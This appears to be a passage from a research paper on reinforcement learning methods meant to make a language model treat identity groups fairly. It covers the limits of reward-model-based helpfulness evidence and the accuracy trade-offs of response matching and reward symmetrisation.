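The evidence on helpfulness is limited because it comes from the same reward model used in training. That model's scores do not seem to rule out some poor replies. After response matching, for example, a list of Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old boy included Space Mountain twice. The test prompts also do not mention any person, so they cannot show whether advice to each group remained equally useful.

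On dependent pairs, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ratings for judgment and tone, while the transformed version kept them close to the starting model's. Both used identity to improve their answers about equally often. But the transformed version was less accurate on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, as one would expect if it had partly learned to ignore identity in general. Reward symmetrisation avoided that loss and kept the ratings on dependent pairs near their starting level, but it lost accuracy on questions that require equal treatment.
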